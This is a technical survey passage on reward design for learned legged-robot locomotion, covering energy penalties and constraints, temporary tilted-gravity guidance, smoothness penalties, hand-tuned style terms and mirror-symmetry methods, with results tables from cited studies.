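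Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, attribute that difficulty to the way the size of a power penalty changes with speed. They charge for energy per distance instead, and keep the term between 0 and 1:

R_en = exp(−Σ |τ_j||q̇_j| / (1000|v_x| + 500|ω|))

R = (R_track + α R_en) · exp(−R_aux)

R_track uses the same tracking formula as the example above, plus a similar term for turning. R_aux penalizes collisions, extreme joint positions and rapid changes in action. Without these penalties, the energy term did not produce acceptable movement.

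Their guideline is to set α to 1, and a straight command of 1 m/s illustrates why. Leaving aside the turning and auxiliary terms, a robot that stands still gets a reward of at most 0.018 + 1. One that walks at the commanded speed, using E joules per metre, gets 1 + exp(−E/1000), which is more unless E exceeds 4,000. The incentive to save energy is mild, since going from 120 to 60 joules per metre adds about 0.055 to the reward, as much as eliminating a speed error of 0.12 m/s.

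With α at 1, a single policy for the Unitree Go1 changed gait on its own as speed increased. On the real robot, it used a four-beat walk up to about 0.4 m/s, a two-beat walk up to 1.1 m/s, a trot up to 1.7 m/s and, above that, a trot with all four feet briefly off the ground. With α at 0, the robot bounced at every speed, and at 0.5 it saved little energy. At 1.5, it stopped moving when commanded to go faster than 1.9 m/s. The same constants also worked for the much heavier ANYmal-C in simulation, which suggests they do not need fine-tuning for each robot.

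### Rough ground and simulator exploits

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) tested an absolute-power penalty on rougher terrain, with 12 training runs per condition on a simulated Unitree Go2. The robot received a height map of the ground, and limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities were constraints separate from the reward. Adding the penalty changed the gait from a bound to a trot and cut cost of transport by 76 percent, from 1.18 to 0.28, but the average terrain difficulty reached during training fell from 3.72 to 3.11 on a ten-level scale.

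The penalty weight rose gradually from 0 to 0.008 over 12,000 iterations, which probably mattered because the full penalty could have discouraged early movement. For a robot of about 15 kg, roughly the weight of a Go2, the bound would use about 174 W at 1 m/s. At the full penalty weight, this would reduce the reward by 1.4, compared with only about 0.33 for the trot, so the robot would have earned more reward by standing still than by bounding.

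The economical policy was more reliable on the real robot, despite its lower terrain score in simulation. It completed four of five attempts at a course with two steps and a ramp, while the policy without an energy penalty completed none. The bound had all four feet in the air about a quarter of the time, which left little room for timing errors. When Kordos and colleagues added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, the bound's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the trot's rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

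The energy penalty alone, though, did not stop the policy from exploiting inaccuracies in the simulated physics. When the limits on the motors and posture were not enforced during training, the penalized policy broke the limit it violated most often in 53 percent of time steps, compared with 0.5 percent when they were enforced. Exploiting the simulator did not make the policy economical either, since its cost of transport was 1.53, higher than that of the policy trained with the limits but no energy penalty.

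### Energy as a constraint

A designer can also set a limit in physical units and let the training algorithm find the weight. If J_R is the expected task return, J_C the expected energy cost and b the limit, the Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximize

J_R − λ(J_C − b)

and after each round updates the multiplier λ, with step size β, by

λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C − b))

While the policy uses too much energy, λ grows and the penalty gets heavier. Once consumption falls below the limit, λ shrinks again.

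Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, turned the problem around. They minimized power subject to a minimum speed, which rules out standing still by definition. Their comparison with fixed weights on a simulated Minitaur, a small quadruped, shows how sharply behaviour can change with the weight. The fixed-weight policies earned their forward speed, capped at the target, minus the weight times power. These are the results for a target of 0.3 m/s:

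| Penalty weight | Average speed (m/s) | Power cost (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.00 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.36 | 155 |
| 0.0003 | 0.46 | 213 |
| 0.0001 | 0.54 | 430 |
| Learned multiplier | 0.34 | 90 |

At a weight of 0.003, standing still earns about −0.15 per step, because this motor model uses power even at rest. The gait found with the learned multiplier would earn about 0.03 at the same weight. Walking was therefore the better choice, but training with the fixed weight failed to find it. At a target of 0.1 m/s, however, the fixed weight of 0.001 almost reached the target while using less power than the learned multiplier.

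Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a real humanoid in *ECO*, using the 70 cm, 4.8 kg BRUCE. They capped energy at 60 joules per 24-second episode, or 2.5 W, for walking at 0.1 m/s. (The published formula for updating λ has the sign reversed, but the accompanying description matches the version above.) They also tried nine fixed penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights saved little energy, and high weights caused falls. On the robot, at about 0.12 m/s, the constrained policy averaged 1.7 W, the fixed-weight policy 3.9 W and a model predictive controller 9.1 W.

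An energy limit in joules still needs tuning, but it is easier to reason about than the weight on an energy penalty. Huang and colleagues trained with caps of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and picked 60 as the best compromise between economy and stability. A policy can satisfy the cap by standing still, so the task reward has to favor walking. The energy limit alone also produced unnatural walking, so the team added a constraint on left-right symmetry. Yu, Turk and Liu had already combined low energy with symmetry for animated characters in 2018.

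### Tilted gravity as a temporary aid

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) changes the physics early in training so that an economical gait is easier to find. The idea comes from passive walkers, unpowered mechanisms that walk down a gentle slope using only gravity and the swing of their legs. The simulated robot, a 33 kg Unitree G1 with 29 actuated joints, stands on flat ground while the simulator tilts gravity five degrees toward the commanded direction. This pushes the robot forward with a force of 8.7 percent of its body weight, about 29 newtons.

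During this phase the reward includes two extra terms. One penalizes positive power, to keep the motors from adding energy that gravity already supplies, but does not penalize braking, because a walking robot needs some braking for balance. The other gives a fixed bonus for moving forward within a broad band of speeds. In the forward-walking study, the tilt and both terms stay at full strength for about 4,200 of 15,000 updates and fade to zero by update 8,300. The rest of training uses normal gravity and the ordinary reward.

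Choi and colleagues trained five seeds of each combination and tested them at four speeds. The full method lowered cost of transport at every speed, with no measurable loss in speed tracking:

| Commanded speed | Ordinary training | Bonus and power penalty, no tilt | Full method | Reduction, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.446 | 0.426 | 0.416 | 6.8% |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.449 | 0.422 | 0.405 | 9.7% |
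| 1.5 m/s | 0.502 | 0.455 | 0.436 | 13.2% |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.579 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 15.2% |

Most of the saving came from the temporary reward terms, and the tilt saved a further 2 to 4 percent. Nearly all of the total saving was in positive work, which fell by 13 percent at 1 m/s and 18 percent at 2 m/s. The tilt did not make stepping appear earlier in training, so faster learning does not explain its benefit. The tilt had to be moderate and temporary. At eight degrees, one of three training runs failed to converge, and in a separate comparison, a permanent five-degree tilt doubled the cost of transport at 2 m/s.

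The experiments also produced two degenerate gaits. With the tilt and the power penalty but no speed bonus, some policies moved on one leg. When commanded to walk backward during the assisted phase, policies hopped on both feet, so the team added a temporary penalty for having both feet in the air.

Ordinary training already included an energy penalty, but at 1 m/s it subtracted only about 0.003 from a tracking reward of up to 1, while the temporary penalty subtracted roughly 0.05. No condition kept a penalty of that larger size from start to finish, so the results do not show whether temporary guidance is better than penalizing energy more heavily throughout training.

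A second experiment crossed the full method with a motion prior, a network trained on 127 clips of human walking that rewards movement resembling them. Each condition used three seeds, and the policies learned to move in every direction. The simulation figures below are for forward commands, and costs of transport compare policies at matched speeds. The last column comes from a real G1 walking forward.

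| Training | Cost of transport, simulated | Speed error (m/s) | Stuck episodes | Cost of transport, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.564 | 0.110 | 0.02% | 0.581 |
| Tilt method | 0.543 | 0.118 | 0.07% | 0.555 |
| Motion prior | 0.498 | 0.256 | 15.95% | 0.521 |
| Both | 0.459 | 0.244 | 4.60% | 0.436 |

On average the tilt method saved 3.8 percent, the motion prior 11.7 percent and the combination 18.7 percent. The combined saving exceeded the sum of the separate ones in all three seeds, but with so few runs this is only suggestive. The motion prior also more than doubled the speed error and often left the robot stuck. Episodes in which the robot barely moved do not count toward cost of transport, which makes the policies that got stuck most look more efficient than they were.

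The hardware test used one policy per condition and a total of 258 metres of walking. When both policies used the motion prior, the tilt method cut cost of transport by 16.3 percent walking forward and 17.0 percent walking sideways, but made no difference walking backward. Without the prior, the forward reduction was 4.5 percent, within the variation between trials. The team had to estimate distance by replaying recorded joint angles through the simulator. In a check on simulated data, these estimates were 91 to 100 percent of the true distance.

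### Whether the cheapest gait looks natural

The gait that uses the least energy for a motor-driven body may not look like an animal's, because similar joint angles can require very different work. Two bodies with identical joint motion have the same joint velocities, but their torques, and therefore their power, depend on mass, limb inertia and ground forces. A knee turning at 2 rad/s needs 10 W if the torque is 5 N·m and 40 W if it is 20 N·m. If the torque opposes the motion, the knee absorbs energy instead. Human tendons also store and return energy, especially at the ankle, while a robot without springs must do all of that work with its motors.

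When Choi and colleagues supplemented the G1's ordinary training with the motion prior, the knee's share of positive leg work fell from 31 to 17 percent, close to the 14 to 17 percent reported for people. The ankle's share doubled, but only to 11 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. Feng and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between joint angles and joint work in the manufacturer's controller for the same robot.

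Some energy-saving gaits depart from the animal pattern. The robot BRUCE learned straighter knees and a steadier body, as in human walking, but not the roll from heel to toe. Huang and colleagues argue that on this robot the roll would take more control effort and a higher foot lift, though they did not measure its energy use. The gait depends on the penalty's formula as well as the robot's body. Liang's Go1 switched from walking to trotting as it sped up, while Kordos's rather similar Go2 trotted at all speeds. Kordos and colleagues suspect this is because their penalty was not divided by distance.

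An odd-looking gait may also mean that training did not reach the most energy-efficient one. Without the motion prior, the G1 trained with tilted gravity took a full stride every 0.34 seconds, which at 1 m/s means steps of about 17 centimetres. Cost of transport does not distinguish such a shuffle from a proper stride at the same speed. With the prior, strides lasted about half a second and the cost of transport was lower, even though the prior rewards only resemblance to recorded human motion. At least on this robot, the shuffle was therefore not the most efficient gait.

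## Smoothness penalties and hand-written style terms

An energy penalty discourages vibrating feet only because vibration uses power. Smoothness penalties directly penalize rapid change in the commands, in the motion of the joints or in the policy's reaction to small changes in its input. Designers usually combine them with other hand-written style terms, such as a penalty for bouncing and a bonus for long steps.

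### Why learned policies chatter

Learned policies often switch their commands back and forth many times a second. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He et al., 2024) attributes this to the idealized motors in simulators. Policies trained with such motors come to rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors cannot follow (Shin, Cha et al., 2025, *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*). A simple task reward does not penalize the rapid switching or the abrupt torque changes.

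Chatter also appears without a body, so idealized motors can't be the only cause. In a toy problem from *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), the policy sees the gap between a number and its goal, and its action changes the number. The ideal action equals the gap, but trained policies learned something close to on-off control, with a large push one way or the other, and oscillated around the goal. The ideal action would have tracked the goal better, so the training was at fault as well as the reward. Mysore and colleagues suspect that policies learn to oscillate early in training and then cannot unlearn it. They also found chatter more likely when a policy acts much faster than the body can respond.

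Exploration noise hides the problem during training. If a policy samples each action around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, the expected squared change in one joint's command from one step to the next is

(change in μ)² + 2σ²

With σ = 0.25, the starting value that Escontrela and colleagues used, the noise contributes 0.125 to a penalty on the sampled actions. A mean that jumps by 0.1 at every step adds only 0.01, so the jitter has little effect on the penalty. It becomes obvious once the engineer turns the noise off to run the robot. But noise may also help. In tests by Mysore and colleagues, algorithms that train randomized policies tended to produce smoother control, perhaps because they explore more widely.

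On a real robot, sensor noise is another cause of jerky commands. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the unevenness of the policy itself. A policy whose output changes sharply with small changes in input turns small measurement errors into large changes in command.

### Four ways to smooth a policy

The most common method subtracts penalties from the reward:

w₁‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² + w₂‖q̈_t‖²

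The first term penalizes changes in the action, and the second penalizes joint acceleration. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found such penalties can even increase oscillation when the task reward is sparse.

CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), the method of Mysore and colleagues, puts the penalty in the policy's loss. If J is the usual training objective, CAPS maximizes

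J − λ_T‖μ(s_t) − μ(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S‖μ(s_t) − μ(s̃_t)‖

Here s̃_t is a random state close to s_t. The temporal term compares the policy's outputs at successive states, and the spatial term compares them at similar states. Both use the mean action, so exploration noise does not obscure them, and both can be differentiated directly with respect to the network weights. A constant output makes both terms zero. *L2C2* (2022) warns that the temporal term holds the policy near a stationary one by linking each action in a run to the next, and that too much regularization may prevent the policy from learning the best behaviour.

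Chen and colleagues penalize the policy's sensitivity to its input. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They approximate this condition by maximizing

J − λ E‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed σ, the expectation is ‖∂μ/∂s‖² / σ², the sum of the squared sensitivities of each output to each input, divided by the noise variance. The same λ therefore penalizes sensitivity more heavily when there is less exploration noise. Despite the name "Lipschitz-constrained policies", the penalty limits sensitivity only on average, so the policy can still react sharply in particular states. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid work typically applied one uniform bound to all inputs. Such a bound restrains useful reactions to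 a tilting torso as much as reactions to joint-sensor noise.

The fourth method is a low-pass filter between the policy and the motors. A simple one is

u_t = βu_{t−1} + (1 − β)a_t

where a_t is the policy's command and u_t the command that reaches the joint controller. At 50 steps a second with β = 0.8, the filter shrinks a command that alternates at every step to a ninth of its size. It also delays slow changes by about 80 milliseconds, and a sudden change is only two-thirds complete after five steps.

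Adding a filter to a finished policy is risky because the body no longer responds as it did in training. In the toy problem, two common filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place is also difficult because the filter's output depends on earlier inputs, so a policy that cannot see recent history may get different results from the same observation and action. Mysore and colleagues trained with filters and histories on simple tasks but could not do so on their drone.

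### What smoothing costs

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on simulated humanoids, with three training runs each. Jitter is the third derivative of the commands. The return measures only how well the robot follows speed and turning commands.

| Method | Action jitter | Energy measure | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
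| Smoothness rewards | 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 |

All three methods removed most of the jitter but reduced the return by 8 to 13 percent. Their returns differ by at most 1.6, about as much as the widest spread between runs of a single method, so their ranking is uncertain. A gradient penalty that was too large hindered learning.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) ranked some of the same methods differently. The paper's own method, DeCap, limits action change, joint acceleration, torque and joint speed, with separate values for arms and legs. Once a joint reaches 70 percent of a limit, the simulated episode may end at random, with a probability that grows as the joint gets closer to the limit. If the episode ends, the policy loses all later reward. The results below are for a simulated Unitree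 G1. Every policy had some form of smoothing, so the table has no unsmoothed baseline.

| Method | Leg action rate (rad/s) | Tracking return | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on action change | 12.0 | 39.0 | 0.28 |
| Same, plus change of that change | 5.9 | 36.0 | 0.30 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.8 | 30.7 | 0.28 |
| DeCap | 5.0 | 35.0 | 0.30 |

Here the gradient penalty produced rougher leg commands and a lower return than the stronger reward penalties. But its speed error was as low as any other method's, so it performed worse on only one of the two performance measures. The results also depend on how heavily the researchers weighted each penalty, so the two studies do not show which method is best.

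On the real G1, the arms' action rate was 0.10 rad/s with DeCap and 0.25 rad/s with the stronger reward penalties, but the legs' rate was almost the same, at 1.03 and 1.04 rad/s. Making the probability of ending the episode rise more sharply reduced violations further in simulation, but raised the speed error from 0.30 to 0.38 m/s. Panchal and colleagues argue that limits in physical units are easier to set than penalty weights, though they still chose the limits by hand after measuring the motion of an existing policy.

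Smoothing reduced accuracy more on Mysore's quadrotor drone, where CAPS was compared with Neuroflight, an earlier controller trained with a heavily engineered reward meant to produce smooth control. In real flight, CAPS drew an average of 4.9 amperes, compared with 22.9 for Neuroflight, but its error in following the pilot's commanded rotation rate was 9.3 degrees per second, compared with 5.2. A conventional hand-tuned controller drew 8.1 amperes and had an error of 5.0 degrees per second. The engineered reward evidently did not prevent chatter, since Neuroflight's commands oscillated even in simulation and slightly more on the drone.

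Ahn and colleagues trained simulated one-legged and two-legged bodies with each of the two CAPS terms alone and compared equally smooth policies. Returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but under strong smoothing the temporal term preserved much more of the return than the spatial term. This is likely because the temporal term restricts the policy only along the path the body takes, while the spatial term restricts it in every direction.

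The temporal term also has some spatial effect. If two states can lead to the same next state, the term pulls both of their actions toward the action in that next state, and so toward each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the expected squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the expected squared temporal penalty. This may not be enough on hardware, since the roughness score in the drone flights was 1.10 with the temporal term alone and 0.16 with both terms.

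The timing of the penalty also matters. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, one standard algorithm reached a return of 3,656 without smoothing, 2,572 with the temporal penalty at full strength throughout, and 4,251 when the penalty grew steadily from zero to the same strength. The gradual penalty produced a higher roughness score than the constant one (0.56 against 0.29), but both scores were far below the 2.29 without smoothing. Ahn and colleagues tuned their own method for this comparison and took the settings of most rivals from an earlier paper, which favours their method over those rivals, but the improvement over a constant penalty does not depend on the rivals' settings.

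### A hand-written reward, term by term

Smoothness terms are usually part of a longer list. An influential list comes from *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), which trained a four-legged ANYmal robot to cross rough ground in less than 20 minutes. Escontrela and colleagues published a version with two task terms and 13 style terms. The task terms give a reward of up to 1 for matching the commanded velocity and up to 0.5 for matching the turning rate. The papers explain only some of the style terms, so several entries in the last column are inferences from the formulas.

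| Style term | Weight | Misbehaviour it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical body velocity | −2 | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rate | −0.05 | Rocking |
| Tilted body | −0.01 | Leaning |
| Joint torque | −0.00001 | Straining, deep crouching |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | Vibrating or flailing limbs |
| Change in action | −0.01 | Chattering commands |
| Contact with parts other than feet | −1 | Walking on the knees, knocking legs |
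| Early end of episode | −0.5 | Falling |
| Joint below its lower limit | −10 | Pushing against the joint's end stop |
| Joint above its upper limit | −10 | The same at the other end |
| Torque beyond its limit | −0.0002 | Relying on impossible torque |
| Long steps | +1 | Many tiny steps |
| Large contact forces | −1 | Stamping |

The joint and torque limits can come from the hardware, but neither paper derives the weights. Rudin and colleagues describe policies that dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low, which they corrected by tuning the weights. Applying the method to the two-legged robot Cassie required another reward for standing on one foot.

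The two published lists also differ. Rudin's own list has nine terms and gives collisions a weight of 0.001, a thousandth of the value above, although both lists give velocity tracking a weight of 1. The robots differ in size, which could justify different torque weights but hardly a thousandfold difference in the collision weight.

For joint acceleration, the weights are 0.001 and 0.00000025. If 12 joints each swing 0.3 radian to either side of their midpoints twice a second, and the acceleration is squared as in Rudin's formula, the average penalty is about 13 with the larger weight and 0.003 with the smaller one. A penalty of 13 would far exceed the task reward, which is at most 1.5, so the larger weight probably reflects different units or a misprint. A designer who copies such a list still has to check how much each term contributes.

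With the smaller weight, the acceleration term penalizes vibration more than walking. If the same joints vibrate by only 0.02 radian 15 times a second, the penalty is 0.047, or 14 times the penalty for the large swings. But a speed error of only about 0.05 m/s lowers this reward by the same amount, so this term alone would not stop a policy from vibrating to track its command more closely.

Together, the style terms reduced the cost of transport of Escontrela's simulated quadruped from between 5.2 and 14.0, depending on speed, to between 1.4 and 1.5. A style reward learned from dog recordings lowered it further. The policy without style terms, which vibrated, matched the target speed more accurately at three of the four speeds. Its errors were at most 0.02 m/s, compared with up to 0.08 m/s for the policy with style terms.

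### Odd gaits caused by the task reward

The bonus for long steps offsets a side effect of the task reward. A reward for matching a constant velocity favours any gait that keeps the body's speed steady. Taking many small steps does this well, and so does trotting, because diagonal pairs of legs take over from each other evenly. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason learned quadrupeds so often trot and need a bonus for keeping their feet in the air. However, the Go2 that Kordos and colleagues trained without an energy penalty learned to bound instead.

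Training can also exploit the air-time bonus. Rudin's 2021 formula subtracts half a second from each foot's time in the air, so short steps reduce the reward. Escontrela's formula has no threshold and, as printed, rewards air time while the foot is still up. A robot that held one leg up permanently would receive a larger bonus at every time step. Giving the bonus only when the foot lands would prevent this.

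The 2022 paper removes the cause instead. The robot receives a target between 1 and 5 metres away and six seconds to reach it, and the task reward depends only on its distance from the target during the last second:

r = (1/T_r) · 1/(1 + ‖x − x*‖²) for t > T − T_r, and 0 before that

x is the robot's position, x* the target, T the length of the episode and T_r the final second. Penalties on torque, acceleration, collisions and abrupt actions apply throughout. As long as the robot arrives in time, it can vary its speed and choose its gait to reduce these penalties without losing task reward.

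ANYmal then learned an asymmetric three-phase gait with larger steps, without needing an air-time bonus. At low speeds it used less squared torque per metre than the velocity-tracking policy, and at high speeds about the same. Velocity tracking reached 95 percent success on stairs up to 22 cm high and gaps up to 15 cm wide, while the new reward raised these limits to 40 cm and 1.2 metres. A constant speed is a poor target for a jump because the robot has to speed up before jumping and slow down afterwards.

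The new reward also produced odd behaviour. When the final reward period was too short, the robot leaned or jumped toward the target at the last moment. It also learned to wait and then sprint, because discounting makes later penalties count for less. At a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a penalty postponed by four seconds counts for 13 percent as much. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for standing still far from the target. They did not fix a third problem. Each policy learned to walk in a single direction relative to the robot's body, often diagonally, and turned the robot around instead of stepping sideways or backward. Training was also less stable, and a different random seed could make a run fail.

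### The limits of smoothness

Dragging legs appeared in Rudin's policies even though training already penalized torque, joint acceleration and action change. A dragging leg can move very smoothly, and dragging it may lower all three penalties. Smoothness terms work best against exploits that depend on fast motion, such as vibrating feet, and do little against slow ones.

Strong smoothing could also slow recovery from a push. If a small humanoid is modelled as an inverted pendulum with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above its standing foot, a push that gives it a speed of 0.5 m/s requires a step of about 13 cm to stop the fall. An 80-millisecond delay, like that of the filter above, increases the required length to 18 cm. A policy trained with the filter can partly compensate by exaggerating its commands, but it must command five times the desired change to achieve it within one control step.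 Penalties on action change add no fixed delay, but they do penalise such sudden corrections heavily.

Experiments have not established how large this effect is. Panchal and colleagues pushed their simulated humanoid every four seconds, and it returned to its commanded speed each time, but they report no recovery times and did not run the test on an unsmoothed policy. Their limits do allow fast corrections, with a maximum joint acceleration of 600 rad/s² in the legs, though only 20 rad/s² in the arms.

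## Mirror symmetry of the policy and of the gait

A robot can drag one leg smoothly and with little torque, so the penalties discussed so far may not correct this fault. Its obvious sign is that the other leg moves differently. Most robots and animals have matching left and right halves. Symmetry constraints require the policy to treat both halves alike, although a policy that does so can still limp.

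### Mirror maps and the optimal policy

The function M_s turns a state into its mirror image, and M_a does the same for an action. For the 21-joint humanoid in *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues, 2019), these functions only swap values and change signs. The left and right knee angles are swapped. The trunk's forward bend stays the same, while its sideways lean, its twist and the body's sideways velocity change sign.

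A policy π is mirror-equivariant if, for every state s,

π(M_s(s)) = M_a(π(s))

If a mirror-symmetric policy commands 0.5 radians for the left knee and 0.1 for the right in some pose, it must command 0.1 for the left and 0.5 for the right in the mirrored pose.

When the body, the ground and the task are all symmetric, a mirrored action in a mirrored state earns the same reward and leads to the mirrored next state with the same probability:

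r(M_s(s), M_a(a)) = r(s, a)

p(M_s(s′) | M_s(s), M_a(a)) = p(s′ | s, a)

The robot can then achieve from the mirrored state anything it can achieve from the original state. If a is a best action in s, M_a(a) is a best action in M_s(s). Hakoda, Liu and colleagues conclude in *Morphological Symmetry-aware Generalized Policy Network for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal policy is equivariant too. Strictly, this follows only if the best action in each state is unique. A robot standing with its feet together may do equally well starting with either foot, so a policy that always starts with the left foot can be optimal without being equivariant.

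Training often produces much worse asymmetry than that, because nothing in an ordinary network links the left leg to the right. The policy has to discover each skill twice, once for each side, through random exploration that is never perfectly balanced. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* that further training tends to magnify an asymmetry once it appears. Their quadruped learned to climb boxes in only one direction and turned around first if it started out facing the wrong way, so it gathered little experience of climbing backward. Even a cart balancing a pole learned two strategies. When the pole started on one side, the cart swung it up immediately, but when the pole started on the other side, the cart let it fall across first.

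### Four ways to impose symmetry

Abdolhosseini and colleagues compared four methods. The simplest adds mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data, with the rewards unchanged. This doubles the data without extra simulation.

The second method, the mirror loss, comes from Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*. They trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and minimized

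L_PPO + w Σ ‖π(s) − M_a(π(M_s(s)))‖², with w = 4

Suppose the policy in the knee example commands 0.2 radians for the left knee in the mirrored pose instead of 0.1. The squared difference is 0.01, and the penalty is 0.04. Yu and colleagues put the term in the loss because it depends directly on the network's weights, so the optimizer can differentiate it. A reward for gait symmetry could be computed only after a full stride, and early in training there are no regular strides to measure.

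Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023), in *Addressing imperfect symmetry*, point out that the strength of the symmetry loss varies even when its weight w is fixed. If the loss is wd², where d is the difference from symmetry, its gradient is 2wd, which is large for a very asymmetric policy and vanishes as the policy approaches symmetry. If asymmetry improves the rest of the objective at a constant rate G, the policy settles where 2wd = G, leaving an asymmetry of d = G/(2w). The effect of the weight also depends on the units of the action, because changing from radians to degrees would multiply the loss by more than 3,000.

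Phase-based mirroring uses a clock that runs from 0 to 1 over each gait cycle. During the first half of the cycle, the policy acts normally. During the second half, the software mirrors the state, feeds it to the policy and mirrors the resulting action. For the two-legged robot Cassie, Abdolhosseini and colleagues used a cycle of 0.8 seconds, so the legs exchange roles every 0.4 seconds. The designer has to choose this rhythm in advance, and the commands may jump when mirroring turns on or off.

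The last method builds equivariance into the network. One way is to use the same network f twice:

left-side action = f(s, M_s(s))

right-side action = f(M_s(s), s)

Mirroring the state swaps the two inputs, which swaps the two outputs whatever the weights are. Joints on the midline need a separate rule. The symmetry is easy to break by accident, because programs usually rescale each input by its average and spread in past data. If these statistics differ between left and right, the rescaled inputs are no longer mirror images. Computing the statistics from the data together with its mirrored copy prevents this.

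### Why mirrored copies can destabilize PPO

PPO assumes that the policy being updated chose the actions in the data. For each action it computes the ratio

π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow band around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A mirrored copy violates the assumption, because the policy did not choose that action in that state. If the policy is lopsided, it might almost never do so.

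Suppose a joint command has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the policy's mean in the mirrored state is 1.0 away from the mirrored action. That action is then about 3,000 times less probable than the mean. With such a small denominator, moving the mean just 0.1 toward the action multiplies the ratio by 4.6, far outside the band. Mittal and colleagues found that this approach made training unstable, and replaced the ratio for mirrored samples with

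π_new(M_a(a) | M_s(s)) / π_old(a | s)

The denominator is now the probability of the original action. This is justified because a mirrored version of the old policy would have produced the mirrored run with the same probability.

The correction works well only if the policy is already fairly symmetric. In the example, if the original action was at the old policy's mean, the new ratio starts at about 1/3,000, so the sample has almost no influence. Mittal and colleagues therefore start with small network weights, which give actions close to zero in every state. In their cart-and-pole task, larger starting weights lowered returns and increased asymmetry. Adding a small mirror loss restored the symmetry but not the performance.

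Algorithms that learn from stored experience are designed to use actions that the current policy would not choose, so mirrored data suit them better. Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain*, used such an algorithm on a simulated quadruped and collected data more slowly, at a rate closer to a real robot's. Mirroring improved performance in walking and running, with ten training runs per condition.

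### Effects on walking and running

Yu and colleagues combined the mirror loss with a heavy penalty on the size of the joint torques, which they call an energy term. Under this penalty, training usually produced characters that stood still or slowly fell over, even with the mirror loss. They therefore added temporary assistance from a virtual spring and damper that steadied the pelvis sideways and pushed it forward at the target speed. Within each episode, the assistance weakened by a quarter every three seconds. Once the character could stay upright for at least six seconds and earn 70 percent of its initial return, the next round of training began with less help, until the final policy walked unaided.

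The table compares policies trained using this assistance, with and without the mirror loss. Asymmetry is the difference between the two legs' average torques, divided by their mean.

| Task | Torque, with loss | Torque, without | Asymmetry, with loss | Asymmetry, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walking | 2.01 | 2.98 | 0.015 | 0.113 |
| Biped running | 5.57 | 6.05 | 0.003 | 0.498 |
| Humanoid walking | 6.20 | 7.84 | 0.008 | 0.069 |
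| Humanoid running | 17.10 | 18.56 | 0.014 | 0.039 |

The mirror loss reduced torque by 8 to 33 percent and sped up learning. Without it, one leg of the running biped exerted about 1.7 times as much torque as the other. But the asymmetry figure can be misleading. A biped trained with a lighter torque penalty and neither aid scored 0.042, better than the 0.113 in the table, although it walked jerkily and used three times the torque of the best policy.

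Abdolhosseini and colleagues used a more detailed measure, which compares the angles and speeds of the left and right joints after shifting one side in time to match the other as closely as possible. A lower score means a more symmetric gait. They trained each method five times on each task.

| Method | Planar walker | Humanoid | Humanoid on stepping blocks | Cassie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.06 | 2.16 | No regular gait | 0.49 |
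| Mirrored copies | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mirror loss | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Phase mirroring | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Equivariant network | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Every method improved on unconstrained training, but none was best in every case. Phase mirroring suited Cassie, which was rewarded for imitating a symmetric reference motion with a fixed rhythm. The methods had no consistent effect on learning speed. The unconstrained humanoid eventually earned a higher return on flat ground than any of the constrained ones, but it failed to cross the stepping blocks in all five runs.

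Torque, however, was less symmetric with the equivariant network. On a percentage version of Yu's asymmetry measure, the humanoid with this network scored 10.6 on flat ground, compared with 6.4 without any constraint. On the stepping blocks it scored 29.0, compared with 4.0 to 7.5 for the other three methods.

### How a symmetric policy can limp

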